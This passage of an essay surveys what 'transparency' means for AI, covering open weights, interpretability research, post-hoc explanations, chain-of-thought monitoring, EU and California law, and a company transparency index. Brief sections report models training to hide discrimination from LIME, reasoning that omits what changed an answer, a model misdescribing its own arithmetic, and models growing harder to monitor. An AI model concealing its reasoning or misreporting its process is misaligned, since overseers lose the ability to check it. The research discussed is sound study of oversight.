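y  = h1 − 2·h2
```

Here max(0, z) means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has nine numbers that training could have set. The four input weights all equal 1. The two hidden steps have biases (constants added to the sum) of 0 and −1. The output weights are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0. Few people could say at a glance what the network does, even though nothing about it is secret.

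A reader has to try some inputs to find out what the network computes. If both inputs are 0, h1, h2 and the output are all 0. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so the output is 1. If both inputs are 1, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0. So for inputs of 0 and 1, the network computes "one or the other but not both".

Network B has the same shape but different numbers. Its output is max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1). It gives the same answers as Network A on those four pairs of inputs, but not on others.

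| x1 | x2 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

The difference follows from the formulas. Network A's output depends only on the sum of its inputs. It rises as the sum goes from 0 to 1, then falls at the same rate. Network B computes the distance between the two inputs. "One or the other but not both" describes the networks correctly only when each input is 0 or 1.

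A tester who could enter only 0s and 1s would never learn that the networks differ. Someone with the weights can work out the difference for every possible input, so access helps here. But different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, doubling the two weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it would not change Network A's output for any input. An auditor who sees that an update changed a model's weights can't tell from that alone whether its behaviour changed.

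The method that worked on Network A's nine parameters does not work on K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion. Reading one per second would take almost 89,000 years. The number of cases also grows quickly with the number of hidden units. Each unit is either zero or positive, so Network A's two hidden units have at most four combinations, but 100 such units could have 2 to the power of 100, or about a million trillion trillion. In a large model, most of the weights also connect hidden numbers to other hidden numbers, and nobody has labelled what those stand for. A reader can therefore see every weight and still not know what the network will do, although some writers call neural networks "white boxes" because all the weights can be visible.

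Researchers with the weights of a large model rely on experiments. They run it on chosen inputs, measure its internal activity, and change some of the numbers inside it to see what happens. They couldn't take those measurements or make those changes if they could only send questions to a chatbot and read the replies. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, says that open-weight models are not transparent. This is fair about the training data and about what a person can learn from reading the weights, but it is too strong if transparency means access, since outsiders can obtain an important part of the system.

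### Why source code shows so little

The same short program could run both Network A and Network B. It would multiply, add, and replace negative numbers with zero, and only the nine numbers it loaded would differ between the networks. Someone who had the program but not the numbers could not tell which network it was running or how that network would treat a given input. A large model's inference code is longer but has the same limitation.

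*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Kroll, Huey and colleagues, is the best-known case against relying on source code. It argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision was fair. Most people can't read code, and even experts have no general method for working out everything a program will do from its text.

Kroll and colleagues also point out that publishing a program does not prove that anyone used it. One of their examples is the lottery the US government uses to select some visa applicants. An official could publish a fair lottery program and then run it repeatedly until a friend won. To rule this out, observers would need evidence about the run itself, including where its random numbers came from.

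Their alternative uses cryptography. Before making any decisions, an agency publishes a kind of digital seal that hides its rule but makes any later change to the rule detectable. For each decision, it publishes a mathematical proof that it applied the sealed rule. People can check, without seeing the rule or anyone's personal data, that the agency applied the same rule to everyone. But a consistently applied rule can still be unfair, so somebody has to examine the rule as well.

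Criticism of transparency can go too far. *Understanding Transparency in Algorithmic Accountability* (2020) objects that critics dismiss transparency as ineffective and then claim that corporate secrecy will keep the useful information from coming out. Both claims can be true only if the useful information is somewhere other than in the material the critics call useless. It often is, for example in the training data or the logs. Source code can also be useful, since training code can reveal that developers chose a bad target, as with the hospital model that predicted costs. Beaudouin and colleagues say that disclosing source code may do little to explain how an algorithm works in general, but that a serious lawsuit or accident investigation would justify handing over the code along with the training and test data.

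Documentation is easier to read than code, but it goes out of date. Bryson, in *Transparency is not binary*, writes that whenever people keep the same information in two places, they eventually update one and forget the other. A programmer who fixes an urgent fault will change the code but may never update the manual. Bryson suggests linking documents directly to the code they describe. The public doesn't need to see that code, as long as people they trust, such as government regulators, can check that the links work.

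Machine learning adds a further problem, because a company can retrain a model without changing the code. A document that matched the code could then describe a model no longer in use. To prevent this, the document would also have to identify the versions of the weights and training data.

### Seeing a system and being able to change it

Ananny and Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that the ideal of transparency rests on a mistaken assumption that people who can see a system can therefore understand it and hold someone responsible for it. Suppose a city publishes everything about the algorithm that sets welfare payments, and a claimant with the right skills proves that it underpays people who move house. If the claimant cannot appeal and no regulator can order a correction, the city can keep using the algorithm unchanged.

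They list ten limits of transparency. Several are about power. Disclosure may change nothing if the organisation has no reason to fear exposure, and it can shift the burden of finding faults onto individuals who lack the time and training. An organisation can also release so much material that the important parts are hard to find. Other limits concern time. A system may change before anyone finishes studying it, and an inspector who sees only its present state may miss how it came to be that way.

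Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system as well as inside it. For the welfare algorithm, this would mean studying the officials who enter the data, the managers who set the targets and the claimants who live with the results. An investigator could not learn from K3.1 Pro's weights, for example, how a particular bank uses the model or who at the bank can overrule it.

Someone who favours access can accept nearly all of this argument. The claimant could not have proved the underpayment without seeing the algorithm or at least its results, so access is useful even though the argument shows it is insufficient. The argument does count against companies that publish weights or code instead of answering complaints. Bryson reaches a similar view from engineering, and says a system is transparent enough when, after something goes wrong, people can tell who was at fault and whether the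 harm was deliberate or negligent.

### Objections to full access and the reply from computer security

The most serious objection to releasing weights is misuse. Someone with a copy can fine-tune the model to help with requests it used to refuse, and the developer can't see this or take the copy back. One way to reduce this risk is to remove hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot did. According to Constantin, Moonshot says it cut the model's hacking skills, but someone with the weights could try to train them back in.

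Privacy is mainly a reason to withhold training data and logs, which can contain medical details or private conversations. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as how they select data and design training tasks. Finally, people can game a system once they know its rules. If a tax office announces that it checks every return claiming more than £5,000 in expenses, some people will claim £4,999.

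Similar arguments in security are more than a century old. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the design. Claude Shannon later put it as "The enemy knows the system being used". Security researchers use "security by obscurity" as a dismissive term for the opposite approach, protecting a system mainly by hiding how it works.

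Hall and colleagues apply this experience to AI. They concede that hiding a design makes an attacker's job harder, because the attacker first has to work out what the system is. But an organisation that depends on secrecy has no protection left once the secret is out, and may not know that it is out. Secrecy also keeps away honest researchers who would have reported flaws that a determined attacker may find anyway.

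Security researchers have developed customs that limit the harm from openness. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the developer privately and delays publication to allow time for a fix. Many companies pay for such reports. However, Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's point that open-source code is more secure only if people study it and developers fix the faults promptly.

The reply works well against the objection about gaming. Taxpayers and their accountants can discover a secret £5,000 threshold by comparing notes, and the tax office might not notice for years. If the office also checks some returns at random, it can say so publicly and still deter cheating.

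The security argument for openness works less well against misuse. Kerckhoffs could let the enemy have the design because each user also had a secret key they could change. An open-weight model with a dangerous ability has no such key, so anyone with enough computing power can use the ability. The usual remedy of releasing an update also fails, because people can keep the old copy. The history of security is a better argument for letting outsiders examine safety tests and training methods than for publishing the weights of every model. Hall and colleagues describe openness in security as a way of deciding what to disclose and to whom, and they do not ask for all weights to be published.

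The security argument also doesn't require anyone to publish private data. Cryptographers publish their ciphers but not the messages people send with them, and patient records in a training set are more like the messages. Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because a company can lose money when a competitor copies its methods, even if its product remains secure. The company could let a regulator or an independent auditor inspect the weights, data and logs in confidence. This would protect its secrets, but the public would have to trust what the inspectors reported.

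## Transparency as understanding of how a model works

Researchers disagree about what a person must be able to do for a system to count as transparent in this sense. The most demanding test is whether the person can work through the whole calculation by hand. Less demanding tests require only that the person know what each part of the model means, or why the model made a particular decision. Even quite simple models can pass one of these tests and fail another.

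Suppose a hospital can choose between two models to predict which patients will need to come back within a month of going home. One is a linear model with 5,000 inputs, such as age, test results, drugs and past diagnoses. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and flags the patient if the total is above a threshold. The other is a decision tree, which sorts patients by yes-or-no questions. It flags patients over 75 who either have been in hospital in the past six months or live alone, so a nurse has to answer at most three questions.

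### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. The paper divides transparency into three kinds: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. Many later surveys use the same names.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The tree easily meets this definition. The linear model may not, since 5,000 multiplications at ten seconds each would take almost 14 hours. But if only 40 of the 5,000 inputs are above zero for a given patient, a person could work out that patient's score in about seven minutes. Lipton noticed a similar difference in large trees. A tree twenty questions deep can have more than a million endings, but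 a person has to answer at most twenty questions about each patient. "Simulatable" could therefore mean that the whole model is small or only that each prediction takes few steps.

Nobody has settled how to measure simulatability either. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured it by how many multiple-choice questions about a formula's output people answered correctly. It mentions another study that measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's actual output. Someone could do well on the second measure by guessing sensibly, without following the calculation.

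A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Each question in the hospital's tree has one. In the linear model, a weight is supposed to show how strongly an input is associated with coming back to hospital. Reading the weights can reveal a serious fault. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients had died less often, but only because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have put them in danger. A doctor who could read the weight on asthma would have a good chance of noticing the problem.

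Weights can also mislead a careful reader. Lipton notes that vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on the model's other inputs. Suppose that among 1,000 older people, 900 are vaccinated and 20% of them catch flu, compared with 30% of the 100 unvaccinated. Among 1,000 younger people, 100 are vaccinated and 4% of them catch flu, compared with 6% of the 900 unvaccinated. The vaccine helps both groups. But across all 2,000 people, 18.4% of the vaccinated catch flu and only 8.4% of the unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are older. A linear model without age as an input will give vaccination a positive weight, and adding age will make the weight negative. In a model with 5,000 inputs, a reader can't easily tell which weights reflect something other than the effect of their own input.

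Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will find a single best set of weights, even on data that nobody has collected yet. If the hospital has fewer patients than inputs, though, many sets of weights can fit equally well unless the procedure includes a way to choose between them. Deep neural networks have no such guarantee. The tree's algorithmic transparency depends on how the hospital trained it, so two identical trees could differ in this respect. Common methods choose one question at a time and can miss a better tree, while some newer methods provably find the smallest one.

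KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) pointed out that when the public talks about transparency, it rarely means a proof about training. Telling a patient that the model's weights are the best available doesn't explain why the hospital flagged them.

Perhaps for that reason, the meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has changed. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) still used it for an understanding of the training process, but *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) used it for an understanding of how the finished model produces an output, for example by copying the label of the most similar past case. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites Lipton but applies the term to models whose mathematical process from input to output can be fully inspected. By that definition, a neural network with published weights could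 arguably be called algorithmically transparent, although Lipton used deep learning as an example of a method that isn't.

### Creel on the algorithm, the code and the run

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel 2020) starts from scientists' difficulties with their own software. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, record about 600 million collisions a second, and software keeps about 100 of them. Some physicists don't want a neural network to do the sorting because they couldn't check why it discarded the rest. These physicists have full access and are well trained, so the problem isn't due to secrecy or a lack of expertise.

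Creel's "functional transparency" means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, that is, the general rules that turn its input into its output. Climate models often lack it. Programmers build them from separate models of the oceans, ice and clouds, and make the parts work together by adding patches that have no scientific rationale. After enough patches, it is hard to state the rules the whole program follows.

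"Structural transparency" means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project to map distant galaxies, ran the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors their colleagues had not known about, even though everybody knew what the packages were supposed to calculate.

"Run transparency" means knowing what happened when a program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. On a balloon-borne telescope, for example, cosmic rays can corrupt the stored data and make the result wrong even if the algorithm and code are perfect.

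The algorithm and code of both hospital models are transparent, since either model would fit in a few lines of a common programming language. But this simplicity doesn't make their runs transparent. Suppose the records software leaves "past admissions" blank for patients who were treated elsewhere, and the program reads a blank as "no". The tree will then miss an 80-year-old who lives with family and left another hospital last week. Even a doctor who has memorized the tree's three questions can't find the mistake without seeing the input data.

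Creel also objects to stepping through a calculation as a test of transparency. A very complicated program can have a few easy paths, such as an input that immediately produces an error message, and someone who has followed one of those hasn't understood the program. Lipton may have meant that a person must be able to follow every path. But there can be infinitely many possible inputs, so in practice the person would need to know how the parts fit together. If Creel is right, working out one score from 40 inputs doesn't show that the linear model is transparent.

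### Walmsley on inner workings and outward honesty

Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, distinguishes transparency about a system's inner workings from "outward" transparency, which concerns the system's relationship with developers, users and the media. A company is outwardly transparent if it is open about why it built the system, describes its abilities honestly and tells people when they are dealing with a machine. Walmsley gives the example of the airline Aer Lingus, which failed to do this when it used a chatbot for customers' first messages on Twitter and didn't mention it unless customers asked. Outward transparency mostly requires honesty, so a company can achieve it even when nobody understands the model.

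Walmsley calls transparency about inner workings "functional", which is confusing because Creel uses the word more narrowly. Walmsley distinguishes two forms, using the example of COMPAS, commercial software that some American courts use to estimate a person's risk of reoffending. COMPAS bases its score on 137 questions, including whether a parent ever went to prison. "Token" transparency would let a prisoner with a score of 80% learn why the system gave that score, while "type" transparency would let the prisoner learn how the system weighs housing against education in general.

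A full answer to the general question also settles the particular one, since anyone with the prisoner's answers could then calculate the score. But an expert might be able to answer the particular question, by seeing that this prisoner scored very highly on a few important questions, without knowing how the system combines all 137. The general answer matters more for deciding whether the system should consider, say, a person's postcode.

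Walmsley thinks transparency about inner workings will often be impossible to achieve for machine learning, and tentatively suggests giving people a way to challenge decisions instead. For example, a prisoner can show that a score was based on a false record without knowing how the software used that record. But discrimination against one person is harder to prove than discrimination against a group, because statistics can reveal a pattern across many people, while someone can usually give a plausible excuse for a single decision.

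### Where the definitions disagree

| What someone must know or be able to do | Linear model with 5,000 inputs | Tree with three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Step through the calculation | Not for the whole model, perhaps for one patient | Yes |
| Say what each part means | Only if the inputs are clear, and the weights can still mislead | Yes, if the inputs are clear |
| Understand the training procedure | Yes, with enough data | Depends on the method |
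| Know the algorithm | Yes | Yes |
| Know how the code carries it out | Yes | Yes |
| Know what happened in one run | Only with records of the run | Only with records of the run |
| Explain the model in general | Partly, since nobody can keep 5,000 weights in mind | Yes |
| Explain one decision | Yes, by listing the inputs that added most to the score | Yes |
| Know its purpose and limits | Depends on the hospital | Depends on the hospital |

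A nurse who wants to check a model's decisions by hand should prefer a decision tree. A statistician who has to retrain the model every month on new data may prefer a linear model, because its training is better understood. Both are using a valid sense of "transparency", so a hospital that asks its supplier only for "a transparent model" could get either.

Authors also disagree about whether having one kind of transparency guarantees another. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats Lipton's three kinds as levels, so that any model a person can step through is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Creel holds that a system can have algorithm, code or run transparency without the other two. Lipton's kinds also seem to be independent. If the supplier replaced the tree's questions with ones like "Is input 17 above 0.4?", anyone could still step through the tree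 in seconds, but nobody could say what its parts meant.

Another question is whether transparency is a property of the model at all. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that people use the word both for a property of AI systems and for what humans are in a position to know about them. The proof about linear models makes their training transparent to the statistician but probably not to the nurse, although the model is the same.

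### The dispute over post-hoc explanations

A neural network with billions of weights fails most of these tests, so researchers looked for ways to explain its outputs without understanding the whole network. In a post-hoc explanation, a separate method accounts for an output after the model has produced it. Lipton lists several kinds, including written explanations, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result, and similar past cases. These explanations appealed to developers mainly because they could keep their most accurate model. People also explain themselves this way. For example, a doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis without knowing what happened in their own brain.

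LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, became one of the best-known explanation methods. To explain why a model diagnosed flu, it makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, for example with the headache removed, and runs the model on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the real patient most heavily. The doctor sees the few factors with the largest weights in this linear model, such as sneezing, headache and no fatigue.

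The small model describes the original model's behaviour only near one case. For example, the output of Network A, one of the two tiny networks described earlier, rises until its inputs add up to 1 and then falls. LIME would report that larger inputs raise the output when the inputs add up to ½, and that they lower it when the inputs add up to 1½. Both reports are correct, but anyone who took either as a description of the whole network would be wrong about half of its behaviour. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argued that most methods of the time were at best reliable near a single case and misleading about the model as a whole.

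Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urged people to use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. Rudin called the word "explanation" misleading because it usually referred to a second model that copied most of what the first one did. A perfect copy would make the original unnecessary, and an imperfect copy sometimes misrepresents what the original does.

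Creel takes a middle position. LIME does give doctors some functional transparency, because it accurately describes how the model behaves around one decision. But the original system never uses the short list of symptoms to reach its diagnosis, so the list would be little help to an engineer trying to repair the system. Creel also discusses a success for post-hoc methods, in which Google researchers generated pictures of what an image-recognition network had learned to call a dumbbell. The pictures included arms, probably because the training photos had shown too few dumbbells without somebody lifting them. The researchers could correct that with new photos, even though they still didn't know how the network recognised anything.

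The risk of deception strengthened the critics' case. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that developers can train a model to hide discrimination from LIME. Many of LIME's altered records don't resemble any real person, so a model can learn to treat those records fairly while still discriminating against actual applicants. Datta and colleagues also warn that explanations that match what people already believe can increase their trust in a faulty model.

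This dispute is now mostly over, and the critics' view of the definitions prevailed. Researchers commonly distinguish models that people can understand directly from explanations added afterwards, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* does. Rudin's practical advice still makes sense for tables of medical or financial records, where a short decision tree may predict well enough. It doesn't help someone who needs a chatbot, because nobody has built one whose workings a person could follow step by step. Researchers have therefore turned to studying large language models' internal activity and the reasoning that the models write down.

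### How much of a large model researchers can explain

Interpretability researchers who study large models mostly pursue something like Lipton's decomposability. They try to find parts of the network that have a meaning and to work out how those parts combine. Writers on AI safety have often called this work "transparency". For example, Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) used "transparency tools" for methods of inspecting a trained model for signs of deception.

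Single numbers inside a language model rarely mean anything. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic dealt with this by training a replacement for some of the model's layers. The replacement imitates those layers but uses many more units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer.

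A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and then helped to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step and had not simply memorised the answer.

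The replacement model chose the same next word as the original in about half of cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The first figure measures how well the replacement imitates the original, while the second depends on the researchers' judgement and their choice of prompts. Even for the successful prompts, the explanation is partial, because the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes and leaves out how it decides which earlier words to attend to. Both figures date from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones studied.

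Rudin's objection applies here too, since the replacement is a second model that imitates the first. The researchers' best reply is that they tested their conclusions by changing activity inside the original model, as in the Texas and California example. LIME offers no such check, because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

### Why written reasoning is doubtful evidence

Many current models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because the steps are in ordinary language, reading them seems like the easiest way to see how a model works. The text can also be part of the calculation, since the model uses the words it has already written to choose the next one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) calls this text a unique opportunity for AI safety because people or software can check it for signs that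 a model intends to misbehave. The paper also warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how companies build models could weaken it.

The main doubt about a model's explanation of its own answer is whether it reflects the process that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear mismatch when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Inside the network, one group of features estimated the rough size of the total while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described carrying the 1, the standard school method. It had probably learned that explanation from texts written by people. The explanation was post-hoc, meaning it was given after the answer, and such explanations can differ from the process they are meant to describe.

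The reasoning a model writes before its answer can also be incomplete. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In the rest, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what changed the answer.

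A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, reveals most when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without it, because the model then has to do some of the work in the text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. A short or empty chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that a model did little work to reach its answer.

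OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text before further training are also better at reasoning without writing anything down. It also found that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning, though it calls its measurements of both abilities imperfect.

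AISI's website files this work under "Model Transparency", which stretches the term beyond interpretability. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), calls an AI agent monitorable to the extent that it can be caught doing something undesirable. Catching an agent doesn't require understanding how it works. For example, a monitor that detects an agent deleting a company's backups can stop it without anyone knowing how its network produced that action.

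## Transparency as disclosure in laws, standards and company reports

Transparency as disclosure only requires a company to tell people certain facts, so a company can meet it without releasing any code or understanding its own model. This makes disclosure easier to legislate than access or understanding. A company can obey an order to publish a document by a certain date even if it can't make its neural network understandable. Laws differ over which facts a company must disclose and to whom, and the European Union's AI Act uses "transparency" for several separate duties.

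### Several duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based (text with the latest amendments, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

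Recital 27 of the EU AI Act defines transparency. It is part of the preamble, which explains the law but imposes no duties. The definition says that a transparent system is traceable and explainable to an appropriate degree. It also says that people should know when they are dealing with an AI, deployers should know what the system can and can't do, and the people it affects should know their rights. The definition therefore covers both understanding a system and disclosing information about it, but it doesn't specify how much explanation is "appropriate".

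Suppose an employer buys software that interviews job applicants through a chatbot and then ranks them, and that the software's maker built it on another company's general-purpose model. Three separate articles apply to this product, and each requires someone to inform a different group of people.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include most software for selecting job applicants. The maker must design the software so that the employer can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The maker must also supply instructions that cover the software's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and how staff should supervise it. Where relevant, the instructions must include how well the software works for particular groups, such as older applicants. The article does not require the maker to give any of this information to applicants.

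Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers disclosure to people who encounter an AI system or its output. Job applicants must be told if their interviewer is a chatbot, unless that is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that other software can detect that it is AI-generated. A business that publishes a deepfake, a realistic fake of a person or event, must say that it is artificial. The same applies to AI-written text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A company can meet all these requirements without explaining how its model works.

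Article 53 covers developers of general-purpose models. The developer in this example must keep technical documentation ready for regulators, tell the software's maker enough about the model to build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's template, the summary lists the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, so a novelist could learn that a certain website was a major source but not whether the model trained on a particular book. Developers of free, open-source models can usually skip the documentation, but they must still publish the summary.

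| Part of the AI Act | Who informs whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider informs deployer | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Article 50 | Provider or deployer informs the people who encounter the AI or its output | 2 August 2026, but 2 December 2026 for marking the output of systems already on the market |
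| Article 53 | Model developer informs regulators, business customers and the public | 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the dates for high-risk systems in July because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes that the delay does not cover the duties to tell people about chatbots and deepfakes. The Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, according to the law firm COBALT, and there is also a voluntary code on marking AI-made content.

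In December 2026, the applicants must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, but the employer can't yet demand instructions under Article 13. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates will mostly be exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A supplier who says today that its hiring software meets the AI Act's transparency requirements may mean only that applicants can tell they are talking to a chatbot.

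### What California requires of frontier developers

California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

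Companies must report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's public records law, but the office must publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

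SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so a company with a weak framework can comply by publishing and following it. But the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the company publishes it.

Both laws use the word "transparency", but they would help different people. A framework on catastrophic risks would be of no use to a job applicant whom hiring software ranked last, and an official investigating a stolen model would learn nothing from a notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot.

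### Definitions in technical standards

Technical standards offer more general definitions, which companies can write into contracts. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terms, defines transparency for both organisations and systems. An organisation is transparent if it communicates appropriate activities and decisions to relevant stakeholders in a comprehensive, accessible and understandable way. A system is transparent if appropriate information about it is available to relevant stakeholders. ISO/IEC 12792, the transparency taxonomy quoted earlier, requires that stakeholders receive the information. If a supplier posts a report about its system on an obscure web page, the system might meet the ISO/IEC 22989 definition but not the ISO/IEC 12792 one.

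Neither standard specifies who decides which information is "appropriate" or "relevant". The taxonomy helps by sorting the possible information under headings, which a buyer can use to list in the contract what the supplier must provide.

IEEE 7001, a standard published in 2021 by an international association of engineers, uses a stricter definition. It covers autonomous systems, such as robots and self-driving cars, and defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, concern the causes of what the system did, and come in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. A misleading explanation therefore does not count as transparency under this definition.

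The standard grades systems from 0 to 5 separately for five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A delivery robot could therefore reach level 4 for its owner and level 0 for the pedestrians it passes. For users, level 1 requires a manual and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, users can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 requires continuous explanations that adapt to the user.

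The definition requires information about the real causes, so today's chatbots don't all reach level 4 just because they answer both kinds of question fluently. When Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1, it gave a clear but wrong answer to a level 3 question.

NIST uses transparency for "what happened", explainability for "how" and interpretability for "why". If the applicant complained about coming last, a log of the ranking would be enough to show what happened. IEEE 7001 would also require the causes of that ranking. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the information required would depend on what the applicant, as a stakeholder, ought to know. A supplier's record could therefore meet one standard's definition but fall well short of another's.

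### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI companies' disclosure on 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model, with one point for each yes. Thirty-four questions concern what went into the model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself and its release, including its abilities, its risks and the company's safety measures. The last 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

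The team asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. It wrote reports for another six from public sources. Two researchers independently scored every answer and agreed on 89%. Companies could contest their first scores, and by the end the average had risen by almost ten points.

The thirteen companies averaged 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. The median score was lower than the average, at 35 for OpenAI, because the top three companies raised the average.

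Companies differed most on what went into their models. IBM earned all 34 points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The index's team suggests that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data and that many see their computing power as a competitive advantage. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying the information was proprietary. Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods. These reasons may be sincere, but IBM's score shows that a company can answer such questions and stay in business. IBM even disclosed that its model cost about $10 million to build.

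IBM's models are much smaller and cheaper than OpenAI's or Google's, though, so it may have less to lose from disclosure. Its customers are also different, since the top three companies sell mainly to other businesses. These businesses take on some of the risk when they build a product on a model, so they are more likely than individual chatbot users to ask how it was made.

### What has changed since 2023

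The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but the three figures don't measure the same thing. The 2025 edition kept only 9 of the earlier 100 questions unchanged, and 55 of its questions were new. The team also made some questions harder. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of its model's abilities, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

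The set of companies also changed. The scores of the nine companies that appeared in both 2024 and 2025 fell by 5 or 6 points on average, about a third of the overall drop. Six companies have appeared in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 |

The average for these six companies rose from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, although the two that led in 2023 are now at the bottom. Part of the rise probably comes from a change in method. The team relied on public information in 2023, but in 2025 five of the six companies wrote their own reports and could include facts they had never published.

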